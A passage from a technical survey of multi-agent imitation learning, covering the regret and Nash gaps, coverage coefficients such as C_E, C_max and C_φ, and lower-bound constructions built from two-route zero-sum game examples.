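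Tang and colleagues go further in a remark, writing that a learner cannot minimise the regret gap without knowing how the expert would act in the states that a deviation reaches. They give no separate proof, and their game alone doesn't prove it, because a learner whose default happened to be action 3 would succeed in it. Completing the proof requires a second game with the same demonstrations, in which the default that was safe in the first game is harmful.

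A zero-sum version of the two-route example provides such a pair of games. Only player 1 chooses the route out of s0. If player 1 goes to s2, neither player receives any reward for the rest of the episode. If player 1 goes to s1, both players stay there for the remaining H − 1 steps, and player 2 chooses a or b at each step. Player 1's actions in s1 have no effect.

The two games differ only in what player 2's choices cost:

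| Player 2's choice in s1 | Payment from player 2 to player 1 in game A | Payment in game B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 per step | 1 per step |
| b | 1 per step | 0 per step |

In both games the expert sends player 1 to s2. In s1 the expert would have player 2 choose a in game A and b in game B. Player 1 then gains nothing by going to s1 instead, and player 2 gains nothing by deviating in s2, so the expert's policies form a Nash equilibrium with zero regret. If the expert's actions in s2 are also the same in both games, the demonstrations have the same distribution.

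Any learner that copies the path to s2 has player 2 choose a in s1 with some probability q. If player 1 deviated to s1, it would receive (1−q)(H−1) on average in game A and q(H−1) in game B. These amounts are the learner's regret in the two games. They add up to H − 1, so at least one is (H−1)/2 or more. For H = 11, the learner's regret is at least 5 in one of the games, while the expert's is zero in both.

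The learner can't choose a different q for each game, because it calculates q from data that look the same in both. If it always chooses a, its regret is 0 in game A and 10 in game B. Flipping a fair coin gives a regret of 5 in each, which is the lowest worst-case regret it can guarantee. Changing q from step to step doesn't lower this, since the chances of making a choice that adds regret in the two games still add up to 1 at every step.

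The learner could also depart from the expert in s0 by sending player 1 into s1 with probability p. Let x be the average amount that player 2 would pay there. Player 1 could gain (1−p)x by always turning, and player 2 could gain px by always making the free choice. If the learner tosses a fair coin in both states, neither player can gain more than 2.5, so the regret is half as large as before. However, when both players obey, player 2 now pays 2.5 per episode, while under the expert it paid nothing. The two possible gains still add up to x, which is at least 5 in one of the games.

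A single driver who copies expert L or R never faces this ambiguity, but in the zero-sum game player 1 can force its opponent to face it and has a reason to do so.

### A theorem for every non-interactive learner

*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) proves a general theorem of this kind for discounted zero-sum games. It measures failure by the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. For every algorithm that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, there is a game in which the expert is in a Nash equilibrium but the learned policy has an expected Nash gap of order 1/(1−γ). More demonstrations don't help, and neither does knowing the transition function.

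Freihaut and colleagues prove this with a family of games in which either player can take both players off the expert's path and into s1 by deviating alone. Each player has at least three actions in s1, one of which is safe. If at least one player takes its safe action, the next state gives no reward to either. If neither does, they go to a state where one player loses reward to the other at every step. The expert would have both players take their safe actions in s1, so neither gains by going there.

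The family contains one game for each possible position of the safe action, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which game it faces. If each player has k actions, the probabilities that the learner's player 1 assigns to its actions in s1 add up to 1, so averaged over the k games it takes the safe action with probability 1/k. In each game, player 2 has a single reply that punishes every unsafe action. Player 1's expected loss, averaged over the games, is therefore 1 − 1/k times the loss from an unsafe action. With three actions and γ = 0.99, this average is about 65, where the largest possible total is 100. In at least one game, the expected loss must be at least as large as the average.

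The published proof counts an equal loss for player 2 and obtains a Nash gap of at least 1/(1−γ). But the transitions as printed leave player 2 one action that player 1 can never punish, so only player 1's loss is certain. This lowers the constant in the bound but doesn't change its order. The printed formula also makes the expert's action in s0 depend on the position of the safe action, so the first step of every demonstration would reveal that position. The argument requires all the games to look the same in s0, as the accompanying text says they do. Having the expert play one fixed action there corrects the problem.

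#### Why a map does not help

In the game with the paid road, a learner that knew the transition function could avoid being exploited. Freihaut and colleagues point out that it would know that action 3 in s1 takes both agents back to the familiar road even if one of them deviates. It could therefore choose a safe action in s1 without knowing what the expert would do there.

Their own construction rules out this escape by giving every combination of actions in s1 a different next state. With three actions each, that makes nine next states, none of which appears in the demonstrations. The learner knows where each combination leads, but not which of those states involve a payment. Games A and B share this feature in a simpler form, since their transitions are identical and only the payments differ.

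A single imitator can use the transition function to return to states it has seen. In these games, the other player benefits from keeping the learner away from those states, and the learner cannot recognise any action that leads back.

Freihaut and colleagues trace the failure to the limits of a Nash equilibrium, which guarantees only that no player can gain by deviating alone. The states with rewards lie beyond s1, and the players reach them only if both depart from the expert's actions. An expert in equilibrium has no need to visit those states, so its records contain no data about them.

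### What would remove the obstacle

#### Known rewards

A learner that knew the rewards in s1 would choose a in game A and b in game B. If it knows all the rewards and transitions, it can in principle compute an equilibrium for the unvisited part of the game without demonstrations of it.

Partial knowledge may not help. The learner gains nothing from being told that the expert is in a Nash equilibrium, because that is true in both games, or from seeing the rewards along the expert's path, because they are all zero.

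Bergerault and colleagues prove that, even when a one-shot game between two players is fully known, it is PPAD-hard to compute the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given error in matching an equilibrium's occupancy measure. This means the problem is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general.

A player that sees its payments during the game could also limit its losses. Suppose player 2 makes its first choice in s1 by coin toss and switches to the other choice if it has to pay. It then pays 1 with probability one half and nothing afterwards, so player 1 gains only 0.5 on average by turning, however long the episode. The bound of (H−1)/2 doesn't cover this player, because it assumes that the learner fixes its choices before play and can't react to payments.

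#### Agents that never deviate

If all agents obey, the value gap is the right measure and an exact copy loses nothing. Tang and colleagues treat the group as one agent that chooses joint actions, so the εH² bound for behaviour cloning still applies. They also prove a bound of order εH for a version of inverse reinforcement learning that interacts with the environment, where ε is now the error per step in matching the expert's return under any candidate reward.

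Practice alone doesn't give the same benefit for regret, because the learner sees where a deviation leads but not what the expert would have recommended there.

Obedience is a strong assumption for a route app because drivers can always take another road. A driver who misses a turn by accident brings the others into s1, just as one who deviates for gain does. However, regret measures what a well-informed agent could gain by deviating. To get that gain, player 1 has to know, or find out by trying, that player 2 will make poor choices in s1.

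Regret also leaves out deviations by groups. The coin-tossing app has zero regret, but if the two drivers agreed to take different routes, each would save 5 minutes on average.

#### A learner that can block the turn

The argument requires that one agent can reach s1 by changing only its own action. If both players had to depart from the expert's actions in s0 to reach s1, a learner that copied the expert in s0 would make s1 unreachable. Its regret would then be zero, however badly it acted in s1. Similarly, if one company drives all the cars, no car can take a road that the company hasn't chosen.

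Penalising the turn may be enough to prevent exploitation. With H = 11 and a learner that flips a fair coin in s1, player 1 gains 5 by turning in either game. A penalty of 5 for entering s1 would remove that incentive, even though the learner still wouldn't know which of the two choices is the expert's. If the learner always chose a, the penalty would have to be 10 to have the same effect in game B.

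## Measures of coverage and the lower bounds they give

An expert enters some states in every episode, some only occasionally, and some never. If player 1's expert in the zero-sum two-route example entered s1 in one episode out of 1,000, a learner with enough demonstrations would learn what player 2 should do there. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on how often they visit the states that matter. Researchers have proposed several measures of how often this happens, which differ mainly in the states they count.

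### A minimum frequency for every state

The crudest measure is the share of time the expert spends in its rarest state. Tang and colleagues assume that d(s) is at least β in every state, for some β > 0. This means no state is off-path, so an exact copy matches the expert everywhere. An inexact copy still makes errors, and a deviating agent may steer the other agents to the states where those errors are largest.

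Tang and colleagues also extend the recoverability parameter from one agent to several. Their constant u bounds how much the agents' actions at one step can change any one agent's expected return, whether everyone follows the expert's recommendations afterwards or that agent keeps applying a deviation while the others follow them. If a wrong turn delays a driver by at most ten minutes, u is ten minutes. If it can cause a crash that ends the trip, u can be as large as the whole return, which is of order H.

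Let ε be the average total variation distance between the learner's recommendations and the expert's, over the states the expert visits. Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap of behaviour cloning is at most of order

εuH/β.

The expert spends at least a share β of its time in each state, and a deviating agent can spend at most all of its time there. The deviating agent therefore visits the state at most 1/β times as often as the expert does, so the learner's average error along the deviating agent's path is at most ε/β. An error at any of the H steps changes the deviating agent's return by at most about u, so the response term is at most of order εuH/β. The same bound applies to the value gap. With ε = 0.0001, u = 2, H = 50 and β = 0.001, the bound is 10, ignoring constants.

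This guarantee is weak when there are many states, because the shares of time add up to 1, so β can't exceed 1/S. For a road network with 200 million states, like the one in the Google Maps route recommender, 1/β is at least 200 million. Tang and colleagues note that 1/β can also grow exponentially with the horizon, for example when the expert reaches a state only through a long series of slips.

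The factor 1/β remains even when the learner can practise in the environment. Tang and colleagues prove the same bound for inverse reinforcement learning, where ε is the error per step in matching the expert's return under every reward function. If a learner matches the return this closely, its actions also differ from the expert's by at most 2ε on average over the expert's states, so the argument for cloning applies. However, the match only weakly constrains the learner's actions in states that the expert rarely visits, because those states contribute little to the expert's return.

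#### Whether the bound is tight

Tang and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form by changing their game with the rewarded path so that the expert sometimes enters s1. The learner errs only in s1, and the rewarded path lasts about u steps. But the expert enters s1 in a fraction 2β of episodes and spends one step there, so its share of time in s1 is only 2β/H. If β stands for a share of time, as in the upper bound, this example gives a regret gap of order εu/β, which is smaller by a factor of H.

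A variant of the two-route example restores the missing factor. Suppose player 1 chooses at every step whether the next state is s1 or s2. The payments in s1 are those of game A, where action a costs player 2 nothing and action b costs it 1. The expert's player 1 chooses s1 with a small probability β each time, and its player 2 always plays a. If the learner's player 2 plays b in s1 with probability δ, its average error over the expert's states is about ε = βδ. A player 1 who always chooses s1 then gains about δH = εH/β. The players' actions at one step affect at most two payments, so u is at most 2, and the regret gap is of order εuH/β.

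### Giving rare records more weight

The factor 1/β arises because cloning measures errors in the states the expert visits, while regret depends on errors in the states that a deviation leads to. Tang and colleagues' algorithm MALICE corrects for this difference by reweighting the expert's records. It extends ALICE, Spencer and colleagues' reweighting method for a single learner that sometimes leaves the expert's path.

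In each round, MALICE runs its current policy in the environment with one agent deviating, and repeats this for every agent and every possible deviation. From these runs it estimates d^φ(s), the share of time that the agents spend in state s under deviation φ. It then gives each of the expert's records from s the weight d^φ(s)/d(s). The weighted average error is

Σ d(s) · [d^φ(s)/d(s)] · error(s) = Σ d^φ(s) · error(s),

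which is the learner's average error along the deviation's path. The loss for the round is the largest such average over all agents and deviations. MALICE chooses its next policy to keep the sum of the losses over all rounds small, and at the end it returns the policy that does best on held-out data.

If the final loss is at most ε, the regret gap is at most of order εuH, without the factor 1/β. Tang and colleagues show that this order is the best possible. A learner that errs only at the first step, with probability εH, has an average error of ε, and if it loses u for each such error, it loses εuH in expectation.

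The two bounds use ε for different quantities, so removing 1/β does not mean that MALICE needs fewer demonstrations. If the expert enters s1 in one episode out of 1,000 and a deviating agent always goes there, each record from s1 gets a weight of 1,000. But 10,000 demonstrations still contain only about ten such records. If the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, the weights make no difference, because the best entry for a state is the same whatever its weight. The weights help a learner that can't match the expert everywhere, by making it more accurate in the states that a deviating agent would visit.

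MALICE needs a lot of computation because it runs its policy with every possible deviation in every round. A deviation specifies an action for each combination of state and recommended action, so with 10 states and 3 actions, one agent has 3^30 deviations, or about 200 trillion. Freihaut and colleagues therefore classify the computation MALICE needs as exponential in the number of states. A developer could restrict MALICE to a short list of deviations, but the guarantee would then cover only those.

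MALICE still requires β > 0. If the expert never enters s1, the weight d^φ(s1)/d(s1) has a zero denominator, and there are no records from s1 to reweight.

### States that a best response reaches

The minimum frequency β includes states that don't matter. If s1 can be reached only when both players depart from the expert's actions, neither player can exploit a mistake there by deviating alone, but β is still 0 if the expert never visits s1.

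In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, their paper of May 2025, Freihaut and colleagues count only the states that a player reaches by a best response. They study two-player zero-sum games in which the expert plays a Nash equilibrium. Their measure is a concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often a deviation visits a state and how often the data do. It can be written as

C_E = max d^σ(s)/d(s),

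where d^σ(s) is how often the players visit s if one of them plays σ and the other follows the expert. The maximum is over all states and over each player's best responses σ to the expert's policy for the other player. (The May paper adds the two players' largest ratios instead of taking the larger one, which at most doubles the coefficient.)

Since d^σ(s) is at most 1, C_E is at most 1/β. If each player's expert policy is the only best response to the other's, there is no other σ to consider, and C_E is 1.

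In the zero-sum two-route example, player 2's expert makes the free choice in s1. Player 1 therefore earns nothing on either route, so an expert that turns into s1 with probability 0.001 is still in equilibrium. Always turning into s1 is also a best response, and it reaches that state 1,000 times as often as the expert does, so C_E is 1,000.

A set of 1,000 demonstrations misses s1 with probability 0.37, and a set of 10,000 with probability 0.00005. If s1 is missing, the learner's regrets in games A and B add up to H − 1, so with H = 11 they average 5. If the demonstrations include s1, they show player 2's choice there, and the learner has no regret. Behaviour cloning's regret, averaged over datasets and the two games, is therefore about 1.8 after 1,000 demonstrations and 0.0002 after 10,000.

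#### The behaviour-cloning bound

Freihaut and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the Nash gap of behaviour cloning after N demonstrations is at most

C · 8/(1−γ)² · √( S·A·log²(2S/δ) / N ),

where A is the number of actions of the player with more of them. The coefficient C has the same form as C_E, but with best responses to the learner's policy instead of the expert's.

The proof divides the Nash gap into one error for each player's copied policy. The error from player 2's copy is at most the difference between what player 1 earns with a best response to that copy and what player 1 would earn with the same policy against player 2's expert. That difference depends on how far the copy is from the expert, averaged over the states that player 1's policy visits when player 2 follows the expert.

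Demonstrations can't estimate this average directly, because player 1 behaves differently in them. The proof therefore uses a change of measure, in which it multiplies and divides each term by the expert's own visit frequency:

Σ d^σ(s) · error(s) = Σ [d^σ(s)/d(s)] · d(s) · error(s) ≤ C · Σ d(s) · error(s).

The sum on the right is the average error over the expert's states, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as demonstrations accumulate. In the two-route example, suppose the copy's only error is a distance of 0.2 in s1. At the step after the turn, its average error over the expert's episodes is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 0.2, the average error over the episodes of a player who always turns.

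The resulting guarantee is very conservative. With C = 1,000, three states, two actions and γ = 0.9, it requires about 90 trillion demonstrations to ensure a Nash gap of at most 1 with 95% confidence. The two-route example needs only a few thousand, because player 2's expert is deterministic and a single visit to s1 is enough.

Freihaut and colleagues write in the May paper that C becomes equal to C_E with unlimited data. That would follow if the copy approached the expert in every state that a player can reach alone, but the copy need not do so in off-path states. Changing the payments in the two-route example shows the consequence.

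### Deviations that would be irrational against the expert

Suppose that player 1 has to pay 1 per step in s1 if player 2 makes the right choice, and receives 3 per step if player 2 makes the wrong one. These are the payments from player 2 to player 1, with a negative number for a payment in the other direction:

| Player 2's choice in s1 | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| a | −1 per step | 3 per step |
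| b | 3 per step | −1 per step |

The expert's player 2 would choose a in game A and b in game B. Player 1 would therefore lose a total of H − 1 against the expert by turning into s1, and nothing by going to s2. Neither the expert's player 1 nor any best response to the expert ever turns into s1, so C_E is 1, its best possible value.

A learner that copies the expert's route can still be exploited. Suppose its player 2 chooses a with probability q in s1. By turning, player 1 receives an average of 3 − 4q per step in game A and 4q − 1 in game B. These sum to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more, and the learner's regret is at least H − 1 in one of the games. Having the learner's player 1 sometimes enter s1 doesn't solve the problem, because the Nash gap, the sum of both players' gains from deviating, is still at least H − 1 in one of the games.

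Turning is a mistake against the expert, but player 1 is facing the copy. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, October 2025) points out that C_E ensures coverage only of states that a rational opponent of the expert might visit. The paper uses a larger coefficient, C_max, which takes the maximum over best responses to every policy the other player might have. In the new game A, turning is a best response to a player 2 who always chooses b, and the demonstrations never visit s1, so C_max is infinite.

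The same example shows why C need not become equal to C_E. If the learner's default in s1 is the wrong choice, turning is a best response to the copy and C is infinite, however much data there is. If the default is right, C is 1 and the copy is safe, but the learner can't tell which case it is in.

Freihaut and colleagues state as a corollary that for every non-interactive algorithm there is a game in which C_E is finite, C_max is infinite, and the expected Nash gap is at least (H−1)/60. The two-route example with the new payments also proves this, with a larger constant. When its payments are divided by 3 to fit the range from −1 to 1 that the paper assumes, the Nash gap is at least (H−1)/3.

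The measures can disagree sharply, as three versions of the two-route example with H = 11 show:

| Version | β | C_E | C_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert turns with probability 0.001, and turning is free against the expert | 0.0009 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The expert never turns, and turning costs player 1 a payment of 1 per step against the expert | 0 | 1 | Infinite |
| Both players would have to depart from the expert's actions to reach s1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

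When only a joint departure leads to s1, β is zero, but a learner that copies the expert in s0 has no regret. When turning lowers the payoff against the expert, C_E is 1, but the learner may have a large regret. C_max correctly indicates whether regret can be large in both cases.

But an infinite C_max doesn't prove that a particular copy is exploitable. If no choice in s1 led to any payment, turning would be a best response to every policy, so C_max would be infinite for an expert that never turned. Yet player 2 could do anything in s1 without regret. The corollary guarantees only that the learner fails in some game with an infinite C_max.

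C_max is also hard to use in practice. Freihaut and colleagues note that calculating it is challenging even for a small grid world. One obstacle is that an imitation learner doesn't know the rewards, so it can't work out which deviations are best responses. If it knows the transition function, it can calculate an upper bound on C_max without the rewards by letting one player do anything while the other follows the expert. For each state, it divides the highest frequency the free player can achieve by the expert's frequency. This bound may be infinite even in a game where C_max is small.

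In the grid world that Freihaut and colleagues tested, two agents race to a goal on a 3 × 3 board. They can't share a square, which gives 72 states. The winner receives 1 and the loser −1. The Nash gap of behaviour cloning stayed roughly constant as the number of expert records grew. When the demonstrations came from a mixture of several equilibria, which together visit more states, the gap was smaller but didn't disappear.

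### Experts that randomize

A single visit to s1 is enough if player 2's expert always makes the same choice there. But in many games, players have to randomize to avoid being predictable. In Matching Pennies, for example, each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match and player 2 wins if they differ, so the only equilibrium is for both to play heads and tails with equal probability. When the expert randomizes, a learner has to estimate a probability, which takes many visits.

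A version of the two-route example with one step in s1 shows how many. In s1, player 2 chooses a or b while player 1 bets on whether player 2's probability of choosing a is above or below q*. If player 1 bets on "above", it gains 1 − q* when player 2 chooses a and loses q* when player 2 chooses b. The other bet reverses the sign of both payoffs.

If player 2 chooses a with probability q, the first bet earns q − q* on average and the second earns q* − q. Player 1 can therefore gain |q − q*| on average by entering s1 and choosing the better bet. In equilibrium, player 2 chooses a with probability q* and player 1 picks each bet with probability 1/2, so neither player expects to gain or lose in s1.

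Let q* be 1/2 + ε in one game and 1/2 − ε in the other. A learner that uses q = 1/2 can lose ε in either game. To reduce this loss in both, it has to infer the game from the expert's choices in s1. For ε = 0.01, that means distinguishing a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time. After n tosses, the observed share of heads has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. Reducing this to 0.01 takes 2,500 tosses, and the learner would still choose the wrong game about 16% of the time.

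The factor of 1/ε² arises because the standard error falls as 1/√n, so cutting ε to a tenth multiplies the number of visits needed by 100. If the expert turns once in 1,000 episodes, C_max is 1,000 and collecting the 2,500 visits takes about 2.5 million demonstrations. With a deterministic expert, a few thousand would be enough.

Freihaut and colleagues prove in the October paper that, for every non-interactive algorithm, there is a game in which a Nash gap of order ε requires a number of demonstrations of at least order

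C_max/ε².

#### The published three-state game

The proof uses two games with the same layout as the two-route example, except that player 2 chooses the road in s0. Both players' payoffs are zero in s2. In s1 they play Matching Pennies, but if both choose heads, player 1 wins 1 + 2ε in one game and 1 + ε in the other, instead of 1. This lowers the equilibrium probability of heads below one half, by amounts that differ by about ε/8 between the games. The learner has to distinguish these two probabilities, which takes on the order of 1/ε² visits to s1.

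C_max is the average number of demonstrations per visit to s1, although the paper describes it as the number of visits to s1 in the data. N demonstrations contain about N/C_max visits, and setting this equal to 1/ε² gives the stated bound.

The expert in this game never chooses to go to s1, because player 1 has an advantage there. If all the data came from the expert's own episodes, C_max would be infinite, so a finite value requires a different source of states. Freihaut and colleagues let the states in the dataset come from any distribution, with the expert supplying the actions. For example, a supervisor could start one in every 1,000 demonstrations from s1.

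The payoffs as printed also let the learner avoid exploitation without any data from s1, because player 1 can toss a fair coin there. Player 2 then breaks even if it chooses tails and loses on average if it chooses heads, so it gains nothing by going to s1 in either game. The published proof does not account for this because it measures the loss within s1 against the value of playing there, not against what player 2 would get by staying on the path to s2. The betting game avoids the problem because its equilibrium value is zero in both s1 and s2, so exploiting any error in q is profitable from the start of the game.

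Suppose turning to enter the betting game reduces player 1's payoff by ε/2. Then no best response to the expert turns, but a learner that can't tell the two games apart still loses at least ε/2 in one of them. The relevant measure is therefore C_max, even when C_E is 1.

#### The difference that remains

For behaviour cloning, the corresponding upper bound on the number of demonstrations is of order

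H⁴ · S · A · C_max²/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. Freihaut and colleagues call cloning "rate optimal" because the upper and lower bounds both contain 1/ε². The bounds still differ by a factor of C_max, in addition to the factors for the horizon, states and actions. With C_max = 1,000, that factor alone is the difference between millions of demonstrations and billions.

The extra C_max seems to come from the proof rather than from cloning itself. Suppose 1,000 of a million demonstrations visit s1. The error in estimating player 2's probabilities there is then about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The proof multiplies the average error over all the expert's states, which is about 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001, by C_max to get 1. This treats all of the average error as if it came from s1, although most of it comes from states the expert visits often.

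Changing the order of the steps avoids this. The error in state s is about √(A/(N·d(s))), because the demonstrations visit the state about N·d(s) times. Its average over the deviation's path is

Σ d^σ(s) · √(A/(N·d(s))) ≤ √( (A/N) · Σ d^σ(s)/d(s) ) ≤ √( C_max·S·A/N ).

The first inequality holds because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. With C_max inside the square root, the number of demonstrations grows in proportion to C_max instead of its square. A summary table in the May paper lists the requirement as linear in the coefficient, but the paper's theorem gives the square. By this calculation, the bounds agree in their dependence on C_max and ε, and only the dependence on the horizon and the numbers of states and actions remains open.

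### Full coverage without recorded actions

All of these measures assume that the demonstrations record actions as well as states. If they record only states, even the best possible coverage is not enough. Bergerault and colleagues prove this with a three-state game in which two different pairs of policies visit every state equally often.

In this game β is 1/3, the highest value possible with three states, and C_E and C_max are at most 3.

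A learner that matches only the state frequencies may learn the pair that earns −1 per step instead of the expert pair's 2/3. The two pairs differ only in player 2's action, so player 2 could gain 5/3 per step by switching to the expert's action, and the Nash gap is at least (5/3)/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 this bound is about 167, and the largest possible gap is 200. Unlike the loss due to off-path states, this loss can occur without the players leaving the expert's path, so they earn less than the expert pair even if nobody deviates.

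### Coverage when the data include payments

A related problem arises when the learner sees the rewards but the data don't come from an expert. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) consider a learner that must compute a Nash equilibrium from a fixed dataset of states, actions and rewards collected by an exploring policy. They prove that data covering an equilibrium aren't enough for this, although data covering an optimal policy are enough when there is only one agent.

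Their proof uses two one-shot games. The entries are payments to player 1:

| | Player 2 plays b₁ | Player 2 plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 plays a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is a₁ and b₁ in game 1, and a₂ and b₂ in game 2. The dataset contains every combination equally often except a₂ with b₁, which never occurs. The dataset therefore covers the equilibria of both games, but the learner can't determine from it which game is being played. However much data there is, any policies the learner chooses have a Nash gap of at least 0.25 in one of the games. If both players choose between their two actions with equal probability, the gap is exactly 0.25 in each game.

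Cui and Du propose a stronger condition, unilateral concentration. The data must cover every combination of policies in which one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything at all. They show that this is enough to learn an equilibrium. Their algorithm is pessimistic, which means that it lowers its estimate of what a player can earn where data are scarce. With n episodes, its Nash gap is at most of order

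√( C*·S·A·B·H³/n ),

up to logarithmic factors. Here A and B are the players' numbers of actions, and C* is the largest ratio between how often a one-sided deviation from equilibrium produces a state and pair of actions and how often the data do.

They also call the condition minimal, meaning that no weaker coverage condition works for all games. In the two one-shot games, the data lack only one of the deviations that the condition requires, and learning fails. Some other games may need less complete data.

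Freihaut and colleagues point out in the May paper that an imitation learner would have no trouble with these two games. The expert's demonstrations would show a₁ and b₁ in game 1 and a₂ and b₂ in game 2, and the learner could copy them without knowing the payoffs. A one-shot game has no off-path states, so examples that are hard for imitation need at least one more step.

The conditions also differ in what they count. C* includes every one-sided deviation and requires records of the resulting actions. C_max includes only deviations that are best responses to some policy, and it counts only states, because an imitator needs only the expert's choice in each state. Both conditions still require records from states like s1 in the game where turning is costly against the expert. An imitator needs these records to learn the expert's choice there, and a learner that sees payments needs them to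 learn what each choice costs.

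## Assumptions that can replace missing coverage

If the expert never enters s1 and the developer can't ask it what it would do there, the developer has to make an assumption. The assumption may link the expert's choice in s1 to choices recorded in the demonstrations, or it may imply that nobody can gain from whatever the learner does in s1. On-path data can rarely show whether such an assumption is true.

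### Similar states call for similar actions

The simplest assumption limits how fast the expert's action can change from one state to the next. If a driver's steering angle changes by at most 5 degrees per metre, and a new position is 2 metres from the nearest recorded one, the angle there is within 10 degrees of the recorded angle. This leaves a range of possible actions rather than a single one, and it doesn't help with a choice between left and right.

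Viano and colleagues analyse a stronger version in their paper on linear Markov games. They describe each state and action by a list of d numbers, called features, such as speed and distance to the next junction. As long as the other player follows the expert, a player's expected reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features. The learner also scores actions by a weighted sum and favours high-scoring ones, so on-path records can determine its policy off the path, as in the earlier braking example.

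Coverage then depends on features instead of individual states. C_max, the coefficient that compares how often deviations and demonstrations visit each state, gives way to

C_φ = max √( φ̄ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ̄ ).

Here φ̄ is the average feature vector along a deviation, and Λ is the average of φφᵀ over the demonstrations, plus a small constant that shrinks to zero as the data grow. The maximum is over steps, players and best responses to any policy in the learner's class.

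Suppose the only features are a constant and the car's speed, and half the records are at 30 kilometres per hour and half at 50. A deviation that leads to a speed of 40 has a coefficient of 1. At 60 the coefficient is 2.2, and at 90 it is 5.1. A measure that treats each speed as a separate state would be infinite in all three cases. If every record were at 50, the coefficient at 90 would also be infinite, because records at a single speed don't determine the slope of a line.

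Viano and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning reaches a Nash gap of ε with on the order of H⁵ · C_φ² · d · B²/ε² demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, where B limits the size of the weights in the game. By this bound, a coefficient C_φ of 5.1 requires about 26 times as many demonstrations as a C_φ of 1.

They describe C_φ as never larger than C_max, but the printed definition allows exceptions because it also counts the deviating player's actions. In a one-shot game, for example, C_max is 1, but C_φ is unbounded if each action has its own feature and the expert always plays heads, because the expert's play doesn't cover a deviation to tails. An exact copy of the expert is still safe in this game.

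A small coefficient isn't enough by itself. If every state and action has the same single feature c, then Λ is c² and C_φ is 1, its best value, even when C_max is infinite. But a learner with this feature gives all actions the same score, however many demonstrations it sees. In the two-route example, it would choose either road with equal probability. Viano and colleagues point out that constant features also violate the assumption of a linear game, unless the next state always comes from the same distribution whatever the players do. Useful features have to ignore irrelevant differences between states but preserve the relevant ones.

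They tested this on the 3 × 3 board where two agents race to a goal, using behaviour cloning with three sets of features:

| Features | Number | Nash gap with more data |
|---|---|---|
| A separate feature for each state and action | 288 | Stayed large |
| Features based on relative similarities between states | 80 | Stayed large |
| Features from a linear neural network | 262 | Fell to zero |

The two sets that failed had fitted the training data perfectly, so accuracy on the demonstrations did not reveal the problem. The number of features doesn't explain the result either, since the smallest set failed and a set almost as large as the biggest succeeded. Viano and colleagues infer from the outcomes that C_φ was small for the network's features and large or infinite for the others. They suggest that developers could use an estimate of C_φ to tell when cloning is unsafe, but leave open how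 to obtain one.

If the features are wrong, the learner can assign high confidence to the wrong action. A learner that gives s1 and s2 identical features has to turn right in both, because the expert turns right in s2. Turning right in s1 is correct for expert R but always wrong for expert L, and more demonstrations would only increase the learner's confidence in that action.

### Games in which nobody can exploit the missing choices

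A developer can look for reasons why the expert's choice in s1 doesn't matter, instead of trying to predict it. A player's policy is dominant if it is at least as good for that player as any other policy, whatever the other players do. Suppose player 1 in the zero-sum two-route game loses 1 per step in s1 if player 2 chooses a, and 0.5 if player 2 chooses b. Player 1 loses nothing by going to s2, so going there is better than turning in either case. The learner can then give player 2 any default in s1 without giving player 1 a reason to turn.

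Bergerault and colleagues prove a general bound for experts whose policies are all dominant. If n players use policies copied with error ε, no player can gain more than

2nε/(1−γ)²

by deviating. To calculate ε, one adds up the absolute differences between a player's copied and expert action probabilities, averages over the expert's states, and takes the largest result for any player. With two players, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 4, while the largest possible gain is 200.

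The proof uses the expert's own policy as a best response to the copies, so a player can deviate most profitably by playing as the expert would. The game then leaves the expert's path only when the other players make copying errors, which begin in states that the demonstrations cover. The bound therefore contains no coverage coefficient.

Dominant policies are rare where players need to anticipate each other. Neither of the two drivers who must cross a river has one, because each driver's better route is the one the other doesn't take. Going to s2 is also not dominant in the version of the two-route game where player 2's wrong choice gives player 1 a reward of 3 per step.

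#### Best responses that change gradually

Bergerault and colleagues also consider a weaker condition, best-response continuity. Suppose the other players' policies differ from the expert's by at most ε, averaged over the expert's states. Let δ(ε) be a limit on how far any best response can then be from the player's own expert policy, averaged over the same states. The Nash gap is at most

(2nε + δ(ε))/(1−γ)².

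This is useful only if δ(ε) shrinks to zero along with ε. In the two-route game with the payment of 3, a learner can copy the expert exactly on the path and default to player 2's wrong choice in s1. The error ε is then zero, but player 1's best response is now to turn instead of going to s2. The condition therefore fails in a game where the missing coverage matters. Assuming the condition means assuming that no player gains by deviating to states the data doesn't cover.

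It can fail even when the expert visits every state. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game in which the expert reaches one state only after a long chain of others, so discounting gives that state almost no weight. Changing player 2's action there barely affects ε but makes a completely different policy optimal for player 1.

They argue that entropy regularization, a reward for randomness, makes best responses change more gradually, and they report numerical support for this. With this reward, a player choosing between two actions might take the one whose reward is 10 lower about once in 22,000 times, instead of never. Every state that the players can reach then becomes on-path, so the remaining problem is a shortage of data rather than unidentifiability. But the reward for randomness has to be part of what motivates the expert, because adding it to the learner's training does not make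 a driver who never turns into s1 start doing so.

#### How hard it is to calculate the gap

If a developer knows the whole game, calculating the Nash gap of a particular set of learned policies is straightforward, because finding each player's best response means solving an ordinary Markov decision process.

Determining what a given imitation error implies is harder before seeing the copy. Bergerault and colleagues prove that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given error is PPAD-hard. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but no efficient general method for finding one is known.

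The proof shows that an efficient algorithm for computing the smallest gap would also identify which actions an equilibrium uses, and the equilibrium is easy to compute from those actions. Unless all PPAD problems can be solved efficiently, no efficient algorithm can compute the best case in general, but upper bounds such as the one for dominant policies still hold.

### Populations too large for one agent to matter

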